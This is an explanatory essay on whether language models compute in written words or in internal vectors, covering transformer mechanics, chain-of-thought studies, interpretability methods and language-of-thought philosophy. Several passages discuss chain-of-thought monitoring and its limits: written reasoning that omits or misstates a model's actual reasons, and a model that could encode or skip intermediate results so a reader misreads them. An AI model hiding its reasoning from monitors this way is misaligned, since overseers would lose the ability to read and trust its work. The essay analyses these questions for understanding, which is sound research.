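# Do language models reason in words or in vectors? The evidence, and what it means for reading their reasoning

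## How a transformer handles text and vectors

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017. Between reading one word and writing the next, a transformer works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read as they would a sentence. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, and researchers disagree about whether the reasoning takes place in those steps or in the vectors. Developers have begun to scan the written steps for signs of misbehaviour, but this is only as reliable as the connection between those steps and what the model computes.

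Much of the disagreement goes back to a few facts about how a transformer is wired.

### From a prompt to the next word

Given the prompt "Rome is the capital of", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 100,000 entries. If each word here is one token, the prompt has five. The model then looks up each token's vector in a table it learned in training, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

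There are now five columns, one for each position in the text, and each has a running vector that changes during the computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

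Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between columns. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel, and at the position of "of", each head assigns a weight to every position up to and including its own. It then mixes transformed copies of those positions' vectors in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the stream at "of". For instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Rome" and so bring information about the city to the position where the model can use it. The feed-forward step works on each column separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares this to looking something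 up in memory, with the first matrix detecting patterns and the second supplying what goes with each pattern.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give the whole update in one line. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

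Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so whatever layer 10 added is still there at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it by adding its negative. The stream's vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

After the last layer, $L$, the model takes the stream at the final position and turns it into a prediction:

$$p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

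Layer normalisation (LN) brings the vector to a standard scale. The matrix $W_U$ then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "Italy", 1 for "the" and 0 for "Lazio", the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities about 84%, 11% and 4%.

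Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass. In the next step, called sampling, the program that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. "Italy" is added to the text as the sixth token, the model looks up its vector in the same table as before, and the next pass begins.

### What passes from one position to the next

Through attention, the sixth column can read some of what the model computed in the first five columns, which the software keeps in memory to avoid computing it again. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer at a new position can reach the states of earlier positions only from layers below its own. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this restriction is odd when a model is generating text, because every layer has already finished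 at "of" by the time the first layer starts on "Italy", yet the early layers still have no access to those deeper results.

A model with just three layers is enough to show who can read what.

| | Position 5, "of" | Position 6, "Italy" |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | Produces the vector from which the program samples "Italy". No layer at position 6 can read this vector. | Can read position 5 as layer 2 left it. |
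| Layer 2 | Leaves a vector that layer 3 can read at every later position. | Can read position 5 as layer 1 left it. |
| Layer 1 | Leaves a vector that layer 2 can read at every later position. | Can read only the input vectors of earlier positions. |
| Input | The vector for "of". | The vector for "Italy", which is all that comes back down from layer 3. |

The table illustrates both sides of the dispute. The arrows that run sideways and up show that a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier positions. Suppose the prompt is a long word problem, and partway through it layer 2 computes that a train arrives at four o'clock. Layer 3 can use that result at any later position, even if "four o'clock" never appears in the text. So a model can use an intermediate result that it has not written down, and a reader who finds no mention of the result cannot conclude that the model never computed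 it.

Only one arrow runs down, from the top of a column to the input of the next, and it passes through the sampled token. To do more early-layer work on something layer 3 has just produced, the model has to write a token that carries the result or compute the result again some other way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) bases its case for reading models' written steps on this fact, because any long enough chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, must at some point go through the text.

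Both halves are true of the standard transformer, so neither side can prove its case from the diagram. They disagree about how much of the reasoning that people care about fits into the upward paths through the layers, and how much needs more steps than those paths allow. One would expect almost nothing difficult to fit into three layers, but this is much less obvious with a hundred.

The downward path also carries very little information. Wang and colleagues put the capacity of one sampled token at no more than the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is under 17 bits for 100,000 tokens. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. The model surely does not use all of that storage for distinct information, but the gap is still very large. A standard transformer sends only the token back down, but Wang and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues have each built models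 that also send vectors.

Besides carrying meaning, each written token adds a new column with a full set of layers, and later positions can use what those layers compute. In principle, extra tokens could therefore help a model even if the words themselves were irrelevant.

### Chain of thought

A model's written working is called a chain of thought, which Wei, Wang and colleagues defined in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. According to *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), others had been training models to produce written rationales since 2017, and Nye and colleagues had used "scratchpads" for intermediate computations. Wei and colleagues showed that a large model could write out its reasoning without further training. They put eight worked examples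 into the prompt, each with a question, some reasoning and an answer, and then asked a new question.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes a question about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only questions and answers, the model replied 27. When the examples also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems, this method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT model and of Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense, and did worse than when they answered directly.

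Two of their control experiments bear on whether models reason in words or in vectors. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots gave it the extra columns without any content, and it did about as well as with no working at all. In the other, the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, too late to help, and the gain disappeared again. This suggests that, at least for those models, both the content of the written steps and their place before the answer mattered. The dots result is poor evidence about what training could achieve, because nobody had trained the models to use dots.

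Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought that had led one model, LaMDA, to correct answers, and found the mathematical reasoning sound in all but two. This doesn't establish that the text describes the computation that produced the answer, and they explicitly left that question open.

Worked examples soon turned out to be unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to get a model to write a chain. The larger change came with reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long chains. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. In the simplest form of this training, nobody grades the chain itself. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain to the model's activations, because training shapes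 both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

The resulting text often resembles rough work on scrap paper. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 21. It tries 5 and 5, gets a product of 25, goes back, and finds 3 and 7. The final answer can be far shorter than the chain before it, and OpenAI hides most of the chain from its users. The strongest models still work this way. In September 2026, Raschka described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a reasoning model of this kind.

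### Finding information in the vectors

A chain of thought can at least be read. For activations, researchers need instruments, and most of these start from the idea of a feature. There is no agreed definition of a feature, but it usually means some property of the input that a person could name, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". The working assumption is that a model represents many features as directions in the space of activations. Ferrando and colleagues repeat a famous illustration from older word vectors: take the vector for "Madrid", subtract "Spain", add "France", and the result lies close to "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" then serves as a direction for "capital of". If features work like this, an activation is roughly a sum,

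$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where each $w_i$ is a feature direction and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present.

A probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects the model's activations on positive and negative sentences, trains a small classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new sentences. If the classifier is linear, it also yields a candidate feature direction, perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations correlate with the labels, but not that the model uses the information. The probe may even have learned the task itself instead of finding the information in the activations, so careful studies train the same probe on scrambled labels for comparison.

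Finding out whether a model uses a piece of information requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe whether the output changes as predicted. The standard version is activation patching. Researchers run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and save one activation, then run it on "Rome is the capital of" with the saved activation in place of the corresponding one. If the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France", the patched activation carried information that the model was relying on. Researchers can also change an activation along a single direction. For example, subtracting a multiple of the sentiment direction from the residual stream is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Written reasoning can be tested in the same way, by editing a step and observing whether the answer changes.

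Interventions can mislead too. Setting an activation to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components also sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones, which can make a component that matters appear irrelevant.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about features into six levels, from weakest to strongest, which are useful for judging how much an experiment has established. The first level is that an activation contains some statistical trace of a feature. The second is that a stated type of decoder can read the feature accurately, and the third is that the method recovers the feature's actual direction. The fourth is that the model behaves as before when the activation is replaced with a reconstruction from features. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed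 route, and the sixth is that the account predicts results that nobody used to build it. A good probe reaches the second level, but most of the interesting claims about reasoning need evidence at the fifth or sixth.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and one with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096. A model plausibly needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This is called feature superposition.

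Shi and colleagues work through the case of three features in a plane. The features, say "French", "dog" and "date", have arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, so any two arrows have a dot product of −½. A feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, or zero if the result is negative.

If only "dog" is present, at strength 1, the activation is the "dog" arrow itself, and the readings are 1 for "dog" and −½ for each of the other two. Setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer, even though there are three features in a space that seemed to have room for only two. If "dog" and "French" are both present at strength 1, each reads ½ and "date" reads −1, which becomes zero. The method finds the right features but halves their strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same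 as when none is present, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

So the scheme works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that their networks behaved accordingly. When they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and the features were often present together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They were frank that it is unclear how far this carries over to real language models, although Ferrando and colleagues cite later evidence of superposition in the early layers of one. (In debates about reasoning, "superposition" can also mean that one vector holds several candidate next steps at once. That is a different idea, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.)

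Superposition makes it hard to interpret a failure to find information in a model's vectors. Shi and colleagues show this with an even smaller example, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. When the features are rare, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder never accounts for more than half of the variation in either, however rare they are. A linear probe that does badly may therefore have missed information that the model's own nonlinear layers could use.

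## What it means to reason in a medium

Whether a model reasons in words depends partly on what "reasoning" means. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that much of the technical literature uses the word just to mean producing intermediate text before an answer. In that sense, models reason in words by definition. Wei and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they left open whether the network was really reasoning, but not in their title. The question is interesting only if reasoning means something like the process of getting from a problem to an answer through intermediate results. The medium is then whatever holds those results, such as ink, speech, tokens or activations, and one process can use several.

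### The argument from arithmetic

One short argument seems to settle the matter in favour of vectors.

1. Every step a transformer takes is arithmetic on vectors.
2. A process that consists of arithmetic on vectors does not take place in language.
3. Therefore transformers do not reason in language.

The first premise is true of the forward pass, though arguably not of sampling, which is the step where words come in. The problem is the claim that arithmetic on vectors rules out language. By the same reasoning, computers couldn't sort names alphabetically because they run on switching transistors, and people couldn't reason in English, even when talking themselves through a crossword clue, because their brains run on firing neurons. Someone could accept these conclusions, but then the conclusion about language models isn't specific to them.

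The argument confuses two levels of description. The standard account of these levels is in *The Philosophy and the Approach* by the vision scientist Marr (1982), who used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level describes what the machine does and why. It adds because addition has the properties shoppers expect of a bill. For example, the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods. The algorithmic level describes the representation and procedure it uses, such as Arabic numerals and the rule of adding from the right and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts. A child with a pencil may be running the same algorithm as the cash register, and Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method.

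Saying that a process takes place in language is a claim about its representations, which belong to the algorithmic level. A list of matrix multiplications doesn't settle that claim, and it isn't obvious which level the list itself belongs to. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, alongside circuits in the brain. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) places analyses of circuits roughly at the algorithmic level when they describe how represented features interact. Both seem reasonable, because the same operation can be described as a few million multiplications or as "add the direction for 'capital of'".

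The choice of representation still matters, as Marr stressed, because it makes some operations easier than others. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of 10, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of 2, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. A defender of the argument can therefore replace the bad premise with the better one that a process does not take place in language if its algorithm works on representations unlike language. This is close to true by definition, but the defender must now also show that a transformer's algorithm is of this kind, which a description of its architecture cannot establish.

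Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe, at the computational level, the problems that people and networks have to solve, while the processes that solve them are subsymbolic and only approximate those systems. The defender could adopt this position. A description of a model as working through sentences could then be right about what the model computes but wrong about how. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues leave the question open, though, and think networks probably fall somewhere between simply implementing a symbolic system and being so different that symbols have no place in the theory.

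Even the repaired argument applies only to the computation between one token and the next. A model that writes 5,000 tokens before answering has passed its work through words 5,000 times, however it computes between them.

### Three questions in place of one

"Does the model reason in words?" runs together at least three questions, which can have different answers:

- Does the written text do causal work in producing the answer?
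- Do the internal states have sentence-like structure, with reusable parts that combine by rules, so that "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" share their parts and differ in arrangement?
- Can someone put the internal states into human words without losing anything the computation depends on?

A thermometer's state can be put into words without loss ("21.3 degrees"), but the state has no sentence-like structure. Conversely, a system could have inner sentences built from concepts no human language has words for, which is one way the language of thought hypothesis could be true. The text could have causal effects in either kind of system.

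A written step can affect the answer without its meaning playing any part. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone can use its information about the streets to navigate, but someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map benefits from it without using that information. A written step might likewise help only because it gives the model another column to compute in.

Yetman uses the map to explain when an internal state represents a feature of the world, and gives four conditions that are together sufficient. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards the feature that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Information here has its technical sense,

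$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the average surprise at the value of $X$ and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the surprise that remains once $Y$ is known. A probe can test only the first condition, and the others call for interventions. If one extends the conditions to written text, the fact that a model does worse without its chain of thought is fairly weak evidence that the content matters. It is much better evidence if changing "3 apples" to "5 apples" halfway through raises the final count by two.

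### Multiplication, a notebook and a code

Suppose someone multiplies 47 by 36 on paper. They write 282 (47 × 6), then 1,410 (47 × 30), and add the two to get 1,692. The written numbers affect the answer. If someone else changes 282 to 382 before the addition, the total comes out as 1,792. But the sheet doesn't show the format in which the person's brain stores "six sevens are forty-two", and the person probably can't describe it either, except to say that they remembered it. So the written steps can be accurate, and necessary for most people, but still leave out most of the processing.

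A well-known philosophical thought experiment ties writing more closely to the mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. A twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who has 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, goes to 51st Street. Defenders of the extended mind conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory and that his belief about the address is partly outside his head. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) applies the extended mind to language models.

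Comparing Otto with his twin is in effect a very clean causal intervention on text, because the notebook entry changes while everything inside the head stays the same. The comparison shows that the entry's content matters, but not that Otto's neurons contain sentences as his notebook does. Being able to read the notebook also doesn't make it possible to read Otto's brain.

A chain of thought meets some of the usual conditions for counting as part of a memory better than it meets others. It is always available while the model is working on a problem. But Otto trusts his notebook automatically, whereas a reasoning model often rejects what it wrote a moment earlier. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), which analyses language models as Turing machines with several tapes, also acknowledges that later computation may not use the written steps at all.

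The last case is a chain of thought with each word swapped for an arbitrary code word. There are two ways to make the swap. The first is to rename every token in the vocabulary, so that "therefore" becomes "gravel", and relabel the model's input and output tables to match. "Gravel" now has the vector that belonged to "therefore", so every activation and probability stays the same. The text has the same causal role and the internal states keep their structure, but a reader without the codebook sees gibberish. The second is to leave the tables alone and paste "gravel" into the chain wherever the model wrote "therefore". The model then receives a different vector and will probably go wrong, unless it has learned the code.

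So whether people can read a chain is a separate question from whether it helps the model reach its answer. The renamed chain is still English in a fairly strong sense, because it keeps the word order and grammar, and a dictionary is enough to restore the original words.

A code that the model itself had learned would be harder to detect. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues illustrate this in *State over Tokens* (2025) with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the earlier ones by the rule $C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$, so that 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program could compute each number and write it down for use in the next step. But it could also write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, if it added 10 to each number when writing it and subtracted 10 when reading it. An observer who didn't know this would misread every number. A program could also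 compute two numbers per step and write down only the second, so half of the intermediate results would never appear.

### Wang's three hypotheses

These cases show what is possible in principle. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) tries to work out what holds for actual models by comparing three hypotheses.

Under H1, multi-step reasoning runs mainly through latent trajectories, the sequences of internal states that carry a model's intermediate commitments. Models should then often settle on an answer before the text shows it, and changing the internal states should alter the reasoning even when the written chain is missing or misleading. Under H2, reasoning runs mainly through the content of the written chain. Editing the text should then have a stronger effect than any other intervention, and a model's commitment to an answer should track what it has written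 so far. Under H0, most of the gains come from generic serial compute (more steps, more samples or more search) rather than from either medium in particular. Using the same amount of compute in another form should then give most of the benefit.

Comparing a model with and without a chain of thought can't decide between these, because adding a chain changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation all at once. Wang therefore asks for experiments that separate the three factors, pair every intervention with a matched control, and fix in advance which result would count for which hypothesis. A minimal design has six conditions:

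- a baseline
- a targeted change to the content of the written text
- a text control with a comparable budget but without the relevant content
- a targeted change to the internal states
- a sham change to the internal states at the same cost
- extra computation alone

The experimenter also measures when the model's answer becomes fixed. Each control rules out a particular alternative explanation. Without the sham control, for example, any effect of changing the internal states might come simply from disturbing the network.

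Wang's case for H1 as the default draws on several earlier findings. Written chains of reasoning often leave out what influenced the answer, internal states can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model finishes writing its reasoning, and researchers have improved models' reasoning by adjusting a few internal features with no written chain. H2 has trouble explaining these findings. H0 explains why more computation helps, but not why particular internal states matter so much. Wang concedes that many of these experiments did not hold the amount of computation equal across conditions, and treats results from probes alone as suggestive.

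Wang also ran experiments on three fairly small open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The experiments compared the best text-based, latent and compute-based techniques, using the same amount of compute for each. Wang had sorted the tasks beforehand by which hypothesis the results should support.

| Task | Expected winner | Actual winner | Lead in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
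| School maths (GSM8K-Platinum) | Latent | Latent | 1.9 |
| Questions across several documents, with a required written plan (HotpotQA) | Text | Text | 2.3 |
| Harder maths (500 problems from MATH) | Compute | Compute | 3.4 |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | None | None | 0.6 |

A more direct test corrupted either the text or the relevant internal states while preserving the other. Corrupting the text did less harm than corrupting the internal states on school maths, by 4.9 points, but more harm on the document questions, by 1.9 points.

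Wang acknowledges that this result is much more qualified than the paper's title suggests. H1 is a working default for ordinary tasks, where nothing forces the model to rely on explicit steps. Wang would abandon H1 if experiments with matched computation repeatedly showed that editing text has more influence than editing internal states, or that extra computation alone recovers the gains.

There are further reasons for caution. The result favouring text follows largely from the design, which made a written plan part of the task. The results on harder maths favoured compute, so "ordinary" may partly mean "easy enough". Written tokens can only affect an answer through the activations they cause, which gives interventions on activations an advantage in the comparison. Surgery on Otto's brain would change where he walks more reliably than an edit to his notebook would, but that wouldn't show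 that he doesn't use the notebook.

### The case for putting text first

The best argument that language models reason in text starts from what reasoning is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define it as a search in which a system starts from a problem $x$ and moves through states $s_1 = f_1(x)$, $s_2 = f_2(s_1)$ and so on, until some test $H(x, s_k) = 1$ indicates that it has reached the goal. This is a search because both the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on what the system has found so far. For example, the model in Raschka's example could not have determined in advance how many pairs of numbers it would have to try.

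A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can't keep going until a problem is solved. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that a single pass cannot in general carry out searches of this kind, whereas a model that writes down partial results can take as many steps as the problem needs. If they are right, a model has to write out intermediate steps to do an open-ended search. Korbak and colleagues make a similar argument about long chains of steps.

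Much depends on how reasoning is defined. Nwadike and colleagues class correct answers that need no explicit step-by-step search as memorisation or "comprehension". A model that silently combined several facts in one pass might well count as comprehending, though many people would call that reasoning. They are mainly concerned with what researchers should evaluate, and they count symbols and records of tool use as external reasoning alongside English. Theirs is therefore an argument for written steps of some kind, not specifically for words.

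Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, accepts that neural networks are subsymbolic but holds that their success shows the power of natural language as a medium of thought. The evidence is that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many domains. The proposed explanation is that language compresses information by keeping the facts people care about and dropping the rest, which makes it feasible to predict what comes next. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3.

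This explains why text is such good material to learn from. It is weaker evidence about how a trained model solves problems, since a system could learn from sentences and then compute with something quite different. But together with the argument from search, it makes a serious case that hard problems need external steps and that language is an unusually efficient way to write them.

### Text as carried state

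Levy and colleagues defend a mixed view. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board, think and add one word. You would write down intermediate results, do some calculations in your head without writing them down, and perhaps use abbreviations that only you understand. You would need the board to solve the problem, but it would be a poor record of how you solved it. Levy and colleagues describe a model's written tokens in the same way, as the state of a computation. The model uses them to take the next step, and they don't have to describe how it produced them.

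*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes attention heads that carry interim results forward by attending to tokens the model has already generated, as if the text were the hidden state of a recurrent network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. It also cites evidence that chains of thought often make false claims about a model's reasons.

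The whiteboard analogy somewhat overstates how much the model forgets between steps. Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information between steps, which is true in the sense that anyone with the model and the tokens could recompute everything else. But a transformer can also access results from its lower layers that were never written as tokens. A closer analogy is a person who, on re-entering the room, immediately regains all the unwritten thoughts that each earlier word on the board had prompted, up to a certain depth.

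With that correction, the mixed view best matches how a transformer works. The model computes with vectors within each step, tokens carry results back to the early layers, and how much of the reasoning appears in the text will vary by task. This view is also the least committal of the three, and it doesn't predict how closely the words will match what the model uses them for. Levy and colleagues raise the possibility that training on huge amounts of human text biases models towards using words in their ordinary senses, since an elaborate private code would go against that training or require extra computation. They leave open whether natural language has any advantage over other ways of carrying the state.

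## Whether vectors can have the structure of sentences

Whether activations can have sentence-like structure is a new version of an old question about the brain, and most of the arguments come from that older debate. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that people think in inner representations that work like sentences. On this hypothesis, the representations have parts with their own meanings, the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement, and thinking consists of operations that respond to that arrangement.

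The inner language needn't be English or any other spoken language. If Fodor is right, a Finn and a Brazilian who watch a dog chase a cat could form the same inner sentence, and so could a baby who hasn't learned to talk. Likewise, a language model could write perfect English without any inner sentences, or have inner sentences that look nothing like English.

### The argument from systematicity

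In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic case against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind as a neural network. They accepted that networks have representations but objected that these representations have no parts.

They compare two simple machines that infer A from "A and B". The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both make the inference correctly, but the expression on the tape literally contains "A", and the same rule would work for any other pair of expressions. In the network, only the label contains "A", and changing the label wouldn't change what the network does. Spreading the representation over many units doesn't by itself give it the structure of a sentence, because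 a pattern across a thousand units can mean "A and B" without any part of it meaning A.

Their main argument, with Ann and Bo in place of their own characters, goes like this:

1. Anyone who can think that Ann loves Bo can also think that Bo loves Ann.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement.
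4. Representations in a network have no such parts, unless the network is running a symbol system.
5. So the mind is not a network, except perhaps in the sense that a network runs the symbol system.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property in the first premise systematicity. To show what its absence would look like, they imagine someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. The learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect the same of animals, which have no language, though they acknowledge that this is an empirical bet. They would find it strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one where the triangle is larger than the square.

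The third premise is an inference to the best explanation, and they defended it partly by saying that nobody had offered another explanation. One alternative they considered was a list of features such as "Ann-as-lover" and "Bo-as-loved", which can represent that Ann loves Bo. But if the features are primitive, "Ann-as-lover" is no more related to "Ann-as-loved" than to "has a handle", so a network could easily have "Ann-as-lover" and lack "Ann-as-loved".

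The exception in the fourth premise leads to a dilemma, which McLaughlin states in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it isn't an alternative to one. The second half was a serious objection to psychologists who wanted a rival theory. It matters much less here, because the question is whether language models have sentence-like structure, and a model that implemented a symbol system would have it.

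Systematic behaviour is also weaker evidence of structure in a language model than Fodor and Pylyshyn took it to be in people. Names appear on both sides of "loves" throughout the training text, so a model could learn to handle both orders even if nothing in its architecture guaranteed this. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected on different grounds that it was wrong to assume networks do without structured representations, because connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build them into networks.

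### Binding Ann and Bo with numbers

The best-known attempt to give vectors the structure of sentences is the tensor product, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky set out in 1990. Suppose Ann is the vector (1, 2) and Bo is (3, 1). The simplest method, adding the two vectors, can't distinguish "Ann loves Bo" from "Bo loves Ann", since both give (4, 3). Adding vectors for the roles as well, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the loved, doesn't help. Both sentences then give (6, 3), because a sum doesn't record which name went with which role.

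Smolensky's solution is to multiply each name by its role before adding. The outer product of two vectors, written ⊗, is a table that contains every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second:

$$\text{Ann}\otimes\text{lover}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Bo}\otimes\text{loved}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding these gives "Ann loves Bo", and the same procedure with the names exchanged gives "Bo loves Ann":

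$$\text{Ann loves Bo}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Bo loves Ann}=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two sentences now differ. To find out who the lover is, multiply the matrix by the lover vector and divide by that vector's squared length, which is 2. For the first sentence,

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

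which is Ann. The second matrix gives (3, 1), which is Bo. This simple method is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they overlapped, some of Bo would leak into the answer. The scheme is also expensive, since names of 1,000 numbers and roles of 10 need a table of 10,000, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies the size again.

A network that can build one of these matrices has everything it needs to build the other, which looks like the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. *Systematicity*, a study that compared networks with people, provides some experimental support. It found that networks built on tensors matched the degree to which people generalise from structure alone, while two common kinds of network did not.

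However, the vector for Ann doesn't appear in the matrix for "Ann loves Bo" the way "A" appears on the tape. In 1990 Fodor and McLaughlin objected that parts which aren't really there can't cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) still found it unclear whether Smolensky's model, or several others from those years, had met the challenge.

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the representational version, a mind has structured representations with propositional content. The computational version adds that thinking consists of computations over those representations. Smolensky's matrices fit the first version well, but whether they fit the second depends on what counts as a part of a representation. Fodor and Pylyshyn required the parts of an inner sentence to correspond to real physical structures in the brain that cause behaviour.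 A more relaxed standard would count Ann as a part of the matrix if changing only her contribution changed the answer to "who is the lover?" and nothing else. The relaxed standard seems better for language models because researchers can test it.

### What to look for in a language model

Smolensky showed what vectors can do, but trained models may not use theirs that way. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) surveys several branches of psychology and concludes that evidence for a language of thought routinely turns up in them. It lists six marks of a language of thought, which make a useful checklist for trained models.

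| Mark | What it means |
|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | The representation has separable parts. The phrase "loud trumpet" has a part for the loudness, but a recording of a loud trumpet does not. |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same whatever role it plays, as "Ann" does in "Ann loves Bo" and "Bo loves Ann". |
| Predicate–argument structure | Some parts apply to others, as "loves" applies to Ann and Bo in that order. |
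| Logical operators | There are parts for "not", "and", "or" and similar words. |
| Inferential promiscuity | One representation can be used in many inferences. "The shop shuts at five" bears on when to leave home and on where the shopkeeper is at six. |
| Abstract content | The representation can be about things with no particular look or sound, such as debt or sameness. |

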